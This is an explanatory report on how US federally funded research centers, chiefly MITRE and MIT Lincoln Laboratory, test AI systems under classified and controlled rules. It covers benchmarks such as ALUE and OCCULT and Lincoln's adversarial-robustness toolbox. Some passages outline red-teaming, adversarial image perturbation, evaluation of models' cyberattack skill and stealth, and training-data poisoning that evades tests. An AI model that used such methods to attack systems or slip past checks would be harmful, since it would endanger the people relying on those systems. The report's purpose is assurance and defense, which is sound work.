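# Restricted AI testing at US federally funded research centers and university-affiliated laboratories

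## What these centers are and the rules they work under

The United States government uses AI for much work that it keeps out of public view, such as finding vehicles in surveillance imagery and searching intelligence reports. These systems need to be tested before officials rely on them. Agencies run some of the tests themselves and pay ordinary companies for others, but much of the sensitive testing goes to research centers that are neither agencies nor ordinary contractors. Many of these are federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). A federal agency, called the sponsor, funds an FFRDC almost entirely, and a university, nonprofit or company, called the operator, runs it for the agency under a long-term agreement. A university-affiliated research center (UARC) is a similar laboratory, within or attached to a university, that has a long-term, largely noncompetitive research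 relationship with a part of the Defense Department.

Five organizations with a public record of restricted AI testing differ in legal form. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) operates Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon University operates the Software Engineering Institute. Both are federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) sponsored by the Defense Department. The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University is a university-affiliated research center (UARC). MITRE and the RAND Corporation are nonprofit corporations that operate six and four FFRDCs, respectively. They are not centers themselves, and some of the rules that bind the centers do not bind them.

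In 2026 the government began a classified review of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. This extended the question of who should do the testing beyond the government's own systems. A current proposal would give these centers a part in the review.

### The words for testing and for secrecy

Suppose the Navy is considering buying an AI system that detects mines in sonar images. *AI assurance*, the broadest term for the work that must follow, means gathering and judging evidence that the system will do what its users need at a level of risk they accept. A Navy office does assurance when it reviews the supplier's records, watches trials at sea and decides whether a crew can depend on the detector. *Test and evaluation*, a narrower defense term, means measuring a system's performance and judging whether it is fit for use. For example, the Navy might run the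 detector on a thousand images with known answers and compare the number of mines it misses with the number the Navy will accept. In *red teaming*, people or programs act as the system's attackers or misusers. A red team might attach odd shapes to a dummy mine until the detector misidentifies it as a rock.

AI testing is restricted when the people doing it may not freely share its inputs or results. A test can be restricted on three grounds, and all three can apply at once.

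- *Classified* information is information whose release officials have judged would harm national security, so that only cleared people with a reason to see it may do so. Sonar recordings from a submarine patrol would be an example.
- *Controlled unclassified information* (CUI) is not classified, but law or policy still requires its holders to protect it. The detector's maintenance manual, with its technical drawings, could fall here.
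- *Proprietary* information is a company's own secret, such as the detector's weights, the learned numbers that fix how a model behaves.

It is not always clear who is responsible for identifying a document as CUI. According to the National Law Review, a proposed change to federal purchasing rules would shift more of that responsibility to the government, while contractors would remain accountable for protecting the information it identifies.

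### The federal rule

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the government's rulebook for buying goods and services, and its section 35.017 sets the terms for every FFRDC. Testing counts as research and development under the FAR's *Part 35* (2026), which defines "development" to include testing and evaluating a potential new product, or an improvement to an existing one, against specific performance requirements. A finished commercial model that an agency takes off the shelf fits that definition less well. In practice, the more important limit is that every job must fall within the particular center's purpose, mission, general scope or special competency.

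An FFRDC exists to meet a special long-term research or development need that neither the agency's own staff nor its contractors can meet "as effectively". Because this standard is comparative, an agency can prefer a center even when a company could do the work. Before setting up a center, the sponsoring agency must determine that existing alternatives are inadequate and that the government has enough expertise of its own to judge the center's work. It must also notify the White House science office and get approval from the head of the agency.

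In return for meeting that need, the center gets access that an ordinary contractor does not, including to sensitive and proprietary data from the government and its suppliers, and to government employees, equipment and facilities. This access is probably what matters most for AI testing, since whoever tests the mine detector needs to use the Navy's recordings and the company's model together. MITRE's *FFRDCs*, a primer by an operator of these centers with an obvious interest in the arrangement, describes a 2011 policy letter from the White House's procurement office that lets FFRDCs and UARCs do work "closely associated" with functions that only government employees may perform. The letter's examples of such work include the technical evaluation of competing bids. So a center can measure two companies' detectors and report which did better, but a government official has to make the choice.

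A center with that kind of access could do a lot of damage if it had something to sell, so the rule requires it to be free from organizational conflicts of interest. These are situations in which an organization's other business could bias its advice or give it an unfair advantage, as when a firm that sells its own mine detector also grades a rival's. The center must also operate in the public interest "with objectivity and independence" and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. The conflict-of-interest safeguards mostly address commercial interests, and the rule's wording does little to settle how far a center can be independent of the agency that supplies nearly all its money.

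The ban on competition follows from the same concern. Every sponsoring agreement, or the sponsor's policies, must forbid the center to compete with non-FFRDC organizations in response to a federal request for proposals, unless the contract is for running an FFRDC. The center may answer requests for information, but it may not go into quantity production unless legislation authorizes it. The ban on competing need not cover the parent organization or its other subsidiaries, so MIT as a university can bid for federal work that Lincoln Laboratory cannot.

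Agencies other than the sponsor can also use a center, which is how one laboratory comes to test systems for several departments. The sponsoring agreement must state whether outside work is allowed and from whom. The outside agency typically relies on the Economy Act, which lets one agency buy services through another. The work is supposed to be unavailable from private companies, so the agency typically also gives the sponsor paperwork explaining why the private sector is not the right source.

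Agreements run for at most five years, and the sponsor can renew them for up to five more years at a time. Before each renewal, the sponsor must conduct a comprehensive review of whether the need still exists, whether other sources could meet it, how well the center has performed and kept its objectivity, whether its management controls costs, and whether it still meets the criteria for being an FFRDC. Renewal is common, so a center can operate for much longer than five years. RAND has operated Project Air Force, one of its four centers, since 1946 (Gallo 2026, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a background paper for Congress).

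Since 1993, Congress has used each year's defense appropriations to ban new Defense Department FFRDCs, and it caps the staff time that existing ones may spend on the department's work. A defense office that wants an FFRDC for AI testing therefore has to find room at one of the ten that the department already sponsors.

### What the 2025 rewrite changed

The FAR is being completely rewritten, and two versions of these rules are in circulation. The official edition, effective March 13, 2026, keeps the old section 35.017. The FAR Council, the group of agencies that maintains the regulation, has also released a plain-language replacement, which agencies can adopt as a formal departure from the official text. The replacement is dated July 24, 2025 in the council's *New Model Deviation Text Posted* (2025). The law firm Wiley wrote in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*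 (September 2026) that virtually all agencies have adopted the council's replacement texts. The council formally proposed a new Part 35 on September 18, 2026, and took comments until October 19, but gave no date for the final rule.

The FAR Council's *Part 35* (2025) keeps most of the substance of the FFRDC rules and moves them to sections 35.401 to 35.409. The provisions on need, special access, freedom from conflicts and five-year terms all remain. The clearest change is to the policy on competition. Under the old text, it was "not the Government's intent" for a center to use its privileged access to compete with the private sector; under the new text, centers "must not" do so. The change is smaller than it looks, because the ban on competing for federal contracts was already mandatory.

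A smaller edit, which may matter more for AI, dropped companies from the list of outsiders from whom a center might accept work. The old text listed "nonprofit or profit organizations", while the new text lists federal agencies, state and local governments and nonprofits. The list only gives examples, and the definition of an outside funder still covers any organization in or outside the government, so an AI developer could presumably still pay a center for a test if the sponsor agreed. Companies do pay for some work at these centers. Businesses funded $256.7 million of FFRDC research and development in fiscal 2025, according to *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*, from the National Science Foundation's statistics office (NCSES).

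### How a UARC differs

No federal statute defines a UARC. The Defense Department sponsors all 15 of them and runs them under its own policies. A laboratory becomes a UARC only after a review of requirements, a competitive selection, and approval by the under secretary for research and engineering. After that, Gallo writes, it typically receives more than $6 million a year from its sponsor without competing for it. Much like an FFRDC, it is expected to know its sponsor's needs deeply, have access to sensitive information, be objective, and have no conflicts of interest.

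A UARC must belong to a university and have education as part of its mission. It also has more freedom than an FFRDC to compete for public and private research contracts, so the Applied Physics Laboratory can pursue work that is off limits to Lincoln Laboratory. Oversight of UARCs is also looser. The primary sponsor of a defense FFRDC must approve every piece of work before it goes on contract, while the military service or agency that sponsors a UARC oversees policy and contracts more generally.

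A center can change from one type to the other. The Applied Physics Laboratory was an FFRDC before it became a UARC, according to MITRE's primer.

### Origins, types and size

The model comes out of World War II, when the government gathered scientists into laboratories to work on radar and the atomic bomb. After the war it wanted to keep that talent, and civil-service rules on pay and hiring made this hard to do inside an agency. MITRE's primer names RAND as the first FFRDC, created by the Air Force in 1947, though MITRE (2025), in a later fact sheet, puts the first founding in 1948. Lincoln Laboratory followed in 1951, out of MIT's wartime Radiation Laboratory. (Gallo places Lincoln itself in the war, which seems to run the two together.)

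These organizations were called "Federal Contract Research Centers" until November 1967, when the chairman of a federal science council renamed them and set out criteria. A center had to get at least 70 percent of its money from the federal government, usually from one agency. It also had to be a separate organization or unit, maintain a relationship with its sponsor for about five years or more, and work mostly in facilities that the government owned or paid for. The number of centers peaked at 74 in 1969. A 1984 policy letter updated the rules, and in 1990 the government added the letter's principles to the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) as section 35.017.

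There are now 41 FFRDCs, officially divided into three types. Twenty-six are research and development laboratories, which develop and prototype new technology. Ten are study and analysis centers, which advise on policy and strategy. The other five are systems engineering and integration centers, which help agencies specify complex systems and whose definition expressly includes testing and verifying performance. MITRE operates four of these five. RAND's centers are all study and analysis centers, so they are probably more likely to analyze AI risks than to run test benches.

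NCSES found that the 41 centers spent $31.8 billion on research and development in fiscal 2025, 98.4 percent of it federal money. Spending rose 0.3 percent from the year before but fell about 2 percent after inflation. The Energy Department, whose national laboratories are mostly FFRDCs, supplied 58 percent of the federal money, and the Defense Department supplied 23 percent.

The table gives federally funded spending in fiscal 2024 for each center that the five organizations run, from figures that Gallo compiled.

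| Center | Operator | Sponsor | Federally funded R&D, FY2024 ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Engineering Center | MITRE | Defense | 1,431.7 |
| Center for Enterprise Modernization | MITRE | Treasury, Veterans Affairs, Social Security | 281.2 |
| Homeland Security Systems Engineering and Development Institute | MITRE | Homeland Security | 250.3 |
| CMS Alliance to Modernize Healthcare | MITRE | Health and Human Services | 248.8 |
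| Center for Advanced Aviation System Development | MITRE | Transportation | 163.8 |
| National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence | MITRE | Commerce (NIST) | 23.6 |
| Lincoln Laboratory | MIT | Defense | 1,360.6 |
| Software Engineering Institute | Carnegie Mellon | Defense | 147.4 |
| Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center | RAND | Homeland Security | 77.6 |
| National Defense Research Institute | RAND | Defense | 71.5 |
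| Project Air Force | RAND | Defense | 47.8 |
| Arroyo Center | RAND | Defense | 37.7 |
| Applied Physics Laboratory (a UARC) | Johns Hopkins | Defense | No separate figure; individual UARCs received from 0.4 to 963 in FY2023 |

The organizations differ widely in size. MITRE's six centers spend about $2.4 billion and RAND's four about $235 million. Lincoln Laboratory alone spends nearly six times as much as RAND's four combined. The closest comparable figure for the Applied Physics Laboratory is the range for UARCs as a group, which counts money that agencies committed in a year, not money that laboratories spent. All these sums cover work on everything from radar to tax systems, not just AI. The survey behind the FFRDC figures sorts spending by funder, type of research and type of cost, but not by subject.

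## MITRE: a laboratory where agencies bring AI systems to be tested

MITRE runs more FFRDCs than any of the other four organizations, and its sponsors range from the Defense Department to the Treasury. As AI spread through the government, people kept asking MITRE's engineers for "one-off" assessments of particular systems. Miles Thompson, a robotics engineer at MITRE, said it built a permanent laboratory because of these requests, according to a Bloomberg report in Stars and Stripes (2024). The AI Assurance and Discovery Lab opened on March 25, 2024, at MITRE's headquarters in McLean, Virginia, with Thompson in charge.

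A one-off test is wasteful because the testers find data, choose measures and set up an environment for a single job. A standing lab can keep all of this for the next test. MITRE's lab has a searchable knowledge base of datasets, measures and tools, with pointers to earlier investigations of similar systems.

### What the lab offers

Federal agencies can bring a system to the lab at any stage, from an idea on paper to a product already in use, according to MITRE's *AI Assurance & Discovery Lab*. An agency with nothing to test yet can get help writing requirements for a system it plans to buy. In its opening announcement, MITRE (2024) named national security, healthcare and transportation as the main fields and said private companies would "soon" be able to use the lab too. The lab has room for 50 people on site and 4,000 remotely.

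Staff can rearrange the space and fit it with sensors to imitate a particular job. Two of the lab's rooms are for experiments with human operators, because an accurate system can still fail if its users trust it too much or ignore it. The lab's test software records what people do on screen while working with an AI system, matches those actions to behaviors of interest to the researchers, and prompts them with questions as they work. Staff test language models in a separate computing environment, especially models that look things up in an agency's documents before answering. They measure whether the model finds the right passages and how often it makes things up.

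MITRE has written a guide to red teaming. The team first learns about the target system from its designers, then plans an attack based on what real adversaries do and carries it out. It reports the results to the system's defenders and works with them on the defenses. The attacks come partly from ATLAS, MITRE's public catalog of ways to attack AI systems.

In its public descriptions of the lab, MITRE does not say what level of classified material the lab can hold. This is odd, since at the lab's opening MITRE's chief technology officer named intelligence analysis as one of the uses that independent assessment would serve.

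MITRE hopes that others will copy the lab. A healthcare version opened at the University of Massachusetts in April 2024, and two months later MITRE held a closed summit for officials from more than 20 agencies. According to MITRE's summary of the meeting, *AI Assurance* (2024), panelists wanted a nationwide network of such labs, with FFRDCs playing a critical role. MITRE had proposed much the same thing at the opening of the Massachusetts lab.

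### The process, and a hospital robot that went through it

*AI Assurance*, a 2024 paper by Robbins, Eris and three MITRE colleagues, sets out the lab's method in four steps: discover what needs assuring, rank the risks, evaluate them and manage them. During this process, the investigators write an *assurance plan*, which is meant to be updated for as long as the system is in use. The plan has 13 parts. Four cover who does the assurance work and under what policies, three describe the system and its risks, and six cover maintaining the system over its life.

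The lab tried the process on five systems, and the paper describes one in detail. MITRE bought a general-purpose robot and wrote software that lets it take hospital patients' vital signs without touching them. The robot finds the patient's room, checks the patient's identity, measures the vital signs with a camera and enters them in the medical record.

*Discovering the needs.* The investigators first break down the planned use by asking what problem the system should solve, what it will interact with, how people might misuse it and what has gone wrong with similar systems. They turn the answers into testable requirements. In the robot's case, this step showed that patients and clinicians have to accept the robot, a need that an ordinary safety review might have missed. Wasting their time therefore counts as a fault even when nobody is harmed.

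*Ranking the risks.* Next they estimate how severe and how likely each risk is, drawing on experts, published guidance and early trials. The ranking depends on the job the system will do. For example, the general weaknesses of a widely used language model may be well known, while nobody has studied how they would affect the work of a benefits office. Two hazards stood out for the robot. It could mistake one patient for another, which would put readings in the wrong record and could lead to the wrong treatment. It was also likely to get lost, which would mostly delay care.

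How much testing a system gets depends on the decision the tests have to support. Early in development, letting future users try a paper mock-up may be enough. Before a purchase, Robbins and colleagues want tests of each component separately, the whole system, the system with its users, and the system in the place where it will work. The robot's evaluation supported the team's first estimates of both hazards.

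The team then changed the robot's design to manage these risks. To prevent mix-ups, the robot now confirms a patient's identity in several ways, such as checking a wristband and asking for a name and date of birth, so that only a series of unlikely failures could put a reading in the wrong record. Hypothetically, if each of three checks missed one error in a hundred and the checks failed independently, all three would miss only one in a million. But a wristband printed from the wrong patient's file could defeat two checks at once. To address the risk of the robot getting lost, the team added a second positioning system, similar to indoor GPS, to check the robot's own estimate of its location.

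New parts can fail in new ways, so the team repeated the process on the completed robot and listed 58 risks. The team tested these offline, in simulation, on the robot and with human participants. It judged that the design controlled them adequately, though some components could be improved.

The last six parts of the plan cover monitoring. They set out who watches the system after release, how people report incidents, and which changes to the system or its surroundings should send it back through the process. For the robot, the team planned a review and automatic tests before any software change, but it did not put these arrangements into practice in the pilot, so the case can't show whether the monitoring works.

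It is also a weak test of MITRE as an outside examiner, because MITRE wrote the software it was examining. In a real purchase, Robbins and colleagues would split these roles, making the government office buying the system responsible for the plan and having an independent testing organization check the risks.

Another of the five pilots is better evidence on that point. MITRE's August 2024 overview of the lab describes a microscope to which a company had added AI that helps diagnose cancer (MITRE, 2024). MITRE's team wrote software that degraded the images in ways that happen in real use, with poor focus, bad lighting, colored distortion and dark edges. The degraded images caused problems in identifying potentially cancerous cells, and the team suggested that the company refine the product before clinical use.

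In a third pilot, MITRE examined systems that check identity documents, like those at airports. It listed several risks, including that face matching might work less well for some demographic groups, and found that false documents could fool the systems. MITRE has described its findings on the microscope and the identity checks without giving error rates or product names. Robbins and colleagues only list the remaining two pilots, which covered a policy search tool and a system that recommends courses of action.

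At the end of the process, the agency gets no pass or fail, but a plan, a list of the remaining risks and a statement of how much assurance the system has reached, and then decides for itself. Robbins and colleagues admit that there is no agreed standard for how much assurance a system needs, given how much harm it could do. Ward, Stanley and colleagues, in *The AI Assurance Landscape (v1.0)*, a later MITRE tool for finding risks, counted more than 50 frameworks and over 500 reports on AI assurance but found no standardized approach. One of the process paper's authors has since worked on the problem with the Defense Department. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), by Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, was written by staff from both MITRE and the department's chief digital and AI office.

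### The Federal AI Sandbox

The lab can also use a supercomputer that MITRE set up in Ashburn, Virginia, in late 2024. A March 2026 fact sheet lists 248 Nvidia H100 chips and 9 petabytes of storage (MITRE, 2026). Together the chips can perform about a quintillion operations per second at the low, 8-bit precision that much AI work uses. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of these chips, so the supercomputer is better suited to smaller, specialized models and running tests.

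All of MITRE's federal sponsors can use the lab, which is approved for controlled unclassified information (CUI). MITRE does not mention any approval for classified data, so sonar recordings from a submarine patrol, for example, would presumably have to go elsewhere.

The fact sheet lists five initial uses: weather modeling and hazard planning, simpler systems for government benefits, cybersecurity for infrastructure and manufacturing, image analysis, and understanding aerospace language. MITRE names no agencies and reports no results. Most of these projects seem to involve building AI, with testing as part of the work. MITRE therefore helps agencies develop AI systems and also offers to evaluate such systems, sometimes with the same equipment. The federal rule's safeguards against commercial bias do not directly address this overlap, because MITRE has nothing to sell in the ordinary sense,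 but engineers can judge a colleague's model too leniently even when they have no financial motive.

### ALUE: testing language models on aviation

MITRE has published much more about its tests of language models than about the systems that agencies bring to it. In September 2025, MITRE (2025) and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) announced the Aerospace Language Understanding Evaluation (ALUE). It came from the Center for Advanced Aviation System Development, the FFRDC that MITRE runs for the Transportation Department. General tests of language models provide little evidence of whether a model can follow the clipped phrases that pilots and controllers use, which can be dangerous to misunderstand.

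The public code covers four kinds of task.

| Task | What the model has to do | How ALUE scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Choose the correct answer to a question from an aviation exam | Share of correct answers |
| Extraction | Copy an exact detail, such as an aircraft's tail number, from a document | Exact match, or partial overlap with the right answer |
| Summarization | Shorten an account of an aviation event | Accuracy and completeness of the claims in the summary |
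| Retrieval | Find the relevant passages in a set of documents and answer from them | Whether it found the right passages and whether the answer is correct |

The ALUE paper, which Eugene Mangortey and three co-authors presented in July 2025, also covers sorting reports by hazard and labeling the parts of air traffic control messages.

Summaries are the hardest of these to score, because two good ones can share few words. ALUE uses a second language model as a judge to split each summary into claims and check them. Suppose a reference summary contains eight facts and the tested model makes five claims, four of which match the reference. Its *precision* is the share of its claims that are right, 4/5 or 0.8. Its *recall* is the share of the reference facts that it covered, 4/8 or 0.5. F1, the usual combined score, is 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 0.62. A model can't get a high F1 by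 making only one safe claim, or by making a hundred claims of which only a few are right.

The judge can be wrong too, and it may favor answers that resemble its own. The sample commands on the benchmark's code page, MITRE's *ALUE*, use the same OpenAI model to write and grade the answers, although the page elsewhere recommends a separate judge to reduce bias.

Mangortey and colleagues found that general-purpose models struggled with aviation tasks unless the prompt was clearly structured and included worked examples. Without this help, the models often gave long or disorganized answers. Neither the paper's abstract nor MITRE's announcement gives scores for individual models. The finding is still useful to agencies, because a careless prompt could make a usable model look bad in a test.

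ALUE's design also suits restricted work. An airline or agency can download the code, add its own data and run the test on its own machines with a model it hosts itself, so nothing sensitive has to leave its premises. However, ALUE covers a fairly narrow subject. *Pre-Flight* (2026), which introduces a rival benchmark for knowledge of airline operations, describes ALUE as aimed at the airspace system and air traffic management.

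*AviationGPT* (2023) describes MITRE's own language model for aviation, which MITRE funded with internal research money. The paper's acknowledgments name two people who later helped write ALUE. This is a much weaker conflict of interest than a vendor grading its own product, and anyone can repeat the tests with the open code.

### OCCULT: measuring skill at cyberattacks

The second evaluation, OCCULT, concerns how models might help an attacker. MITRE's engineers started work on it in spring 2024 because most existing cyber tests of language models were one-offs or covered narrow tasks such as hacking competitions, Marissa Dotter said in an August 2025 interview with Infosecurity Magazine (*MITRE*). Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues presented the framework and three trial benchmarks in *OCCULT* (February 2025).

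In the first benchmark, the model answers multiple-choice questions about the methods of real attackers. Details such as user names and network addresses change from run to run, so a model can't simply recall an answer it has seen before. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, was the first to get more than 90 percent right. It scored 91.8 percent on a version named TACTL-183, compared with 85.2 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *MITRE Details New Framework OCCULT for Managing AI Security Threats*, an article on the trade site Cyber Security News.

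The second benchmark gives the model a description of an invented company's accounts and permissions and asks it to find the weak points that BloodHound, an established tool for mapping such networks, would find. According to the same site, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model identified 52.5 percent of the high-value targets.

In the third, the model acts on its own in CyberLayer, MITRE's simulation of a working network. The researchers count the steps it takes and the traces it leaves that a defender could notice. Cyber Security News reported that in one scenario a smaller Llama 3.1 model reached its goal in 8 steps and left 32 traces, while Cohere's Command R+ needed 34 steps and left 200. Kouremetis and colleagues found marked gains over earlier versions in both the Llama family and Mistral's Mixtral family.

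The simulation comes closer to measuring what a model can do than the 90 percent figure, which got the attention but measures knowledge. A model might name the right technique in a quiz but fail to carry it out when a command returns an unexpected error.

These scores are also old, and MITRE does not appear to have published OCCULT results for newer models. A RAND study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), found that AI as of April 2026 made offensive cyber skills much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. In an earlier RAND study, AI tools had given participants no statistically significant help. The models that agencies are likely to worry about today are probably much more capable than the ones OCCULT ranked.

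### The NIST centers and the offer to companies

On December 22, 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, announced two AI centers for MITRE to operate. One is meant to help American manufacturers become more efficient. The other is meant to protect critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, from cyberattack by detecting threats as they happen, automating responses and predicting failures. The agreement builds on the cybersecurity FFRDC that MITRE already runs for NIST, though MITRE (2025) did not describe the centers as FFRDCs. The new centers will use the assurance lab and the Sandbox.

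These centers exist mainly to speed up the use of AI, and testing is a secondary purpose at best. NIST's acting director spoke of wanting to "remove barriers to American AI innovation". Someone at MITRE may be urging manufacturers to adopt a kind of system that colleagues are checking for faults. Both jobs are reasonable, and a good test can speed up adoption by giving buyers confidence, but the pressure on testers is to favor adoption.

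A more serious problem is that MITRE has not made clear who requested or paid for the microscope test, given that the lab offers its services to companies as well as agencies. When the lab opened, a MITRE senior vice president promised both an "objective, independent analysis" to add to their own testing. By August 2024, the microscope was on the list of completed cases, and its manufacturer had received the report.

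Suppose a company pays MITRE to test software that spots fraudulent tax returns. A year later, the Treasury asks the MITRE center it sponsors to compare bids from several suppliers, including that company. MITRE would be reluctant to contradict its earlier report. It would also know one bidder's secrets from a private job, and the other bidders would have good reason to complain.

The federal rule does not forbid such work if the center's sponsor allows it and the center stays free of organizational conflicts of interest. MITRE itself has more freedom than its centers because the ban on competing for federal contracts does not have to apply to the corporation.

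The rules that govern the conflict therefore depend largely on whether the lab belongs to one of the centers or to the corporation. In announcing the NIST agreement, MITRE called the lab and the Sandbox "MITRE's investments", which suggests that the corporation paid for them. If company tests are corporate work, MITRE's own policies and its contracts with agencies mostly govern the conflict.

MITRE has not said publicly how it keeps the two kinds of work apart. The opening announcement, the August 2024 overview and the process paper do not mention separate teams, a waiting period before MITRE advises an agency on a product it has tested for the maker, or a duty to tell the agency about the earlier test. MITRE may well have such safeguards in its contracts or internal rules. They would matter even more if the government asked MITRE to assess frontier models, because the developers could also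 be paying it for tests.

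## MIT Lincoln Laboratory: open test software for closed defense systems

MITRE invites agencies to bring AI systems to its lab, whereas MIT Lincoln Laboratory's public contribution is test software that it gives away for others to run on systems outsiders never see. The Defense Department, now calling itself the Department of War, supplied 94 percent of Lincoln's funding, according to the laboratory's *2025 Impact Report* (2026). Much of the laboratory's work is on missile defense, satellites, secure radios and similar technology, and some of it is classified.

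One test from that report illustrates how little Lincoln may publish about a result. Its engineers connected NorthPole, an IBM chip for running AI models, to the sensors on a research aircraft and flew it over Joint Base Cape Cod in Massachusetts. The chip picked out test vehicles on the ground as fast as the images came in. Lincoln writes that it did so "accurately" and with "significantly less power" than other commercial AI chips. It doesn't say how many vehicles the chip missed or how much power it used, so readers can't compare it with a rival chip.

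### What Lincoln told NIST

In 2021 NIST asked for advice on the AI Risk Management Framework it was drafting. Nine Lincoln staff, including Kratkiewicz and Staheli, replied with *Response to the NIST RFI on an Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. They complained that the testing in many academic papers was ad hoc, which made the results hard to compare. They wanted testers to set robustness requirements before testing a system, and they described several kinds of stress test. A targeted test uses disturbances the system is likely to meet in a particular job, such as fog for a harbor camera. A broad test uses general disturbances, such as noise or missing data. An adaptive test searches for any input that makes the system fail.

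Kratkiewicz and colleagues also warned that if an attacker has tampered with a model's training data and testers draw their examples from the same data, the model may pass with the flaw intact. Systems that keep learning after release are also hard to test because nobody knows how they will change. They therefore wanted monitoring to continue during use, and a plan for responding to failures to be written before the system goes into service.

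Lincoln's staff thought that no single measure would be enough and that some would conflict. For example, making a model more robust might make it less fair or less private, and the people who have to choose between these goals are often not AI specialists. The staff also wanted ways to measure the quality of the tests themselves.

Most of their practical requests were for shared tools. They asked for a common interface through which test software could examine any AI system, and a standard set of attacks to replace homemade ones. They also wanted tools for reverse engineering models that companies keep secret, and a public catalog of AI vulnerabilities like the one for ordinary software. They expected the catalog to be hard to build, because a flaw may depend on the data a model was trained on.

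In the comments, Lincoln recommended that FFRDCs assess new AI technology before government users adopt it. Lincoln is itself an FFRDC, so it has an interest in that advice, but it later built some of what it had asked for. Two of the nine contributors to the comments, Olivia Brown and Michael Yee, co-wrote both papers that introduced Lincoln's test software.

### The Responsible AI Toolbox

*Tools and Practices for Responsible AI Engineering* (Soklaski, Goodwin and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Responsible AI Toolbox, a software library for measuring and improving a model's robustness. A robust model keeps giving the right answer when its input changes slightly. Someone who knows a vision model's inner workings can often make it name the wrong object by altering a picture so little that a person barely notices.

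Random noise is a poor way to find such changes, so the toolbox searches for them. Ordinary training keeps the images fixed and adjusts the model to reduce its errors. The toolbox's search keeps the model fixed and adjusts the image to make the error worse. In symbols, it looks for the change δ that makes

L(f(x + δ), y)

as large as possible. Here x is the image, y is the right answer, f is the model, and L is the *loss*, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The tester puts a limit, ε, on the size of δ. One common measure of size is the L2 norm: square the change to each pixel, add up the squares and take the square root.

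The most popular search method works in small steps. At each step, the software calculates which way to nudge each pixel to raise the loss, nudges them all, and shrinks the total change if it exceeds the limit. After a set number of steps, it checks whether the model still answers correctly. Repeating this for a whole test set at several limits gives a *robustness curve*, which plots accuracy against the maximum change allowed.

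MIT Lincoln Laboratory's tutorial for the toolbox, *Building Workflows for Cross Validation Training and Adversarial Robustness Analysis* (2023), uses small networks that read handwritten digits as an example. A convolutional network, a common design for images, correctly identified 98.7 percent of the unaltered test images. With changes to each image limited to size 1, its accuracy fell to 9.9 percent, about the same as guessing among ten digits. With a limit of 2, it got every image wrong. Each image is 28 pixels by 28 pixels, so a change of size 1, spread evenly, would alter each pixel by 1/28, or about 3.6 percent of the range from black to white.

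A simpler network got just under 96 percent of the unaltered images right, and its accuracy was still 22.8 percent at a limit of 1. The network that read unaltered digits more accurately was therefore more easily fooled by altered ones. Lincoln found the same pattern when it trained both designs on the other half of the training data. A buyer who checked only accuracy on unaltered images would have picked the wrong network for a hostile setting.

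These models are teaching examples that nobody had trained to resist attack, so we can learn almost nothing about any defense system from their scores. The search also ran for only ten steps. A longer one might find damaging changes that this one missed, so a model's true worst-case accuracy can be lower than its measured score.

A bug in test software could make a weak model look strong, so Soklaski and colleagues also describe how they test the toolbox itself. They often have no independent answer to compare its output with, so they check that it follows general rules. For example, shrinking an oversized change back to the limit twice should give the same result as doing it once, and a program can check this on many generated inputs. A companion library, hydra-zen, saves the complete settings of each run with its results so someone else can repeat the test.

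The Defense Department funded the work, partly through an Air Force program with MIT. Lincoln marked the paper and the code with Distribution Statement A, which allows anyone to have them. The code also has an open-source license, according to its home page, MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Responsible AI Toolbox* (2023).

### A common interface for the Defense Department's tools

Lincoln's toolbox was one of many. IBM had a library of attacks, the company Two Six had a testbed for running them, and others had tools for explaining which parts of an input influenced a model's output. A testing office that wanted to combine several tools had to write its own code to connect them.

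The Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) is the Defense Department's attempt to fix this. The department's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) runs the program. CDAO's *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (2022) describes the vision as a set of advanced test programs that work together. A later CDAO briefing, *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), lists the problems that led to the program: many of the department's testers had little experience with AI, tools were hard to scale across its many computing environments and missions, and there were too few tools for realistic field conditions.

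JATIC covers only model testing, starting with image classification (naming what is in a picture) and object detection (finding where things are in it). CDAO has separate kinds of testing for whether the model works inside a larger system, whether people can use it well, and whether it can carry out a mission against a realistic enemy. A detector could do well in tests with every JATIC tool and still fail because its alerts reach the crew too late.

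The briefing credits "MIT" with two of the program's tools, the Responsible AI Toolbox and a "jatic toolbox" of shared definitions. "Jatic toolbox" is probably an early name for Lincoln's Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering library (MAITE), which also provides shared definitions. *Technologies for Reliable AI Test and Evaluation* (Hamilton, Botkin and colleagues, 2024), a short paper by seven Lincoln staff, confirms that a CDAO-funded program was paying for a library to simplify AI testing. Hamilton and colleagues demonstrated the library by comparing two vision models on clean and altered images.

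MAITE mainly defines what each part of a test must accept and return, and it contains few tests of its own. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Overview of MAITE Protocols* (2025) describes five parts of a test.

| Part | What it must do | In a test of a vehicle detector |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Return one item with its correct answer and notes about it | An aerial photograph, the true position of each vehicle, and an ID |
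| Data loader | Hand over items in batches | Thirty-two photographs at a time |
| Augmentation | Take a batch and return a modified one | The same photographs with haze added |
| Model | Take a batch of inputs and return answers | A box around each suspected vehicle, with a label and a confidence score |
| Metric | Compare the model's answers with the correct ones | The share of vehicles that the detector found |

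A developer can meet these definitions without rebuilding a model by writing a wrapper, a short piece of code that translates between the model's own format and the shared one. If the department has ten detectors and eight sets of images, testers need 18 wrappers, one for each detector and each set, where they might otherwise need a separate translation for each of the 80 pairings. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *MAITE’s Vision for Interoperability in AI Test and Evaluation* explains the lab's hope that this saving will lead to more compatible parts, which will attract more users, who will then write more parts.

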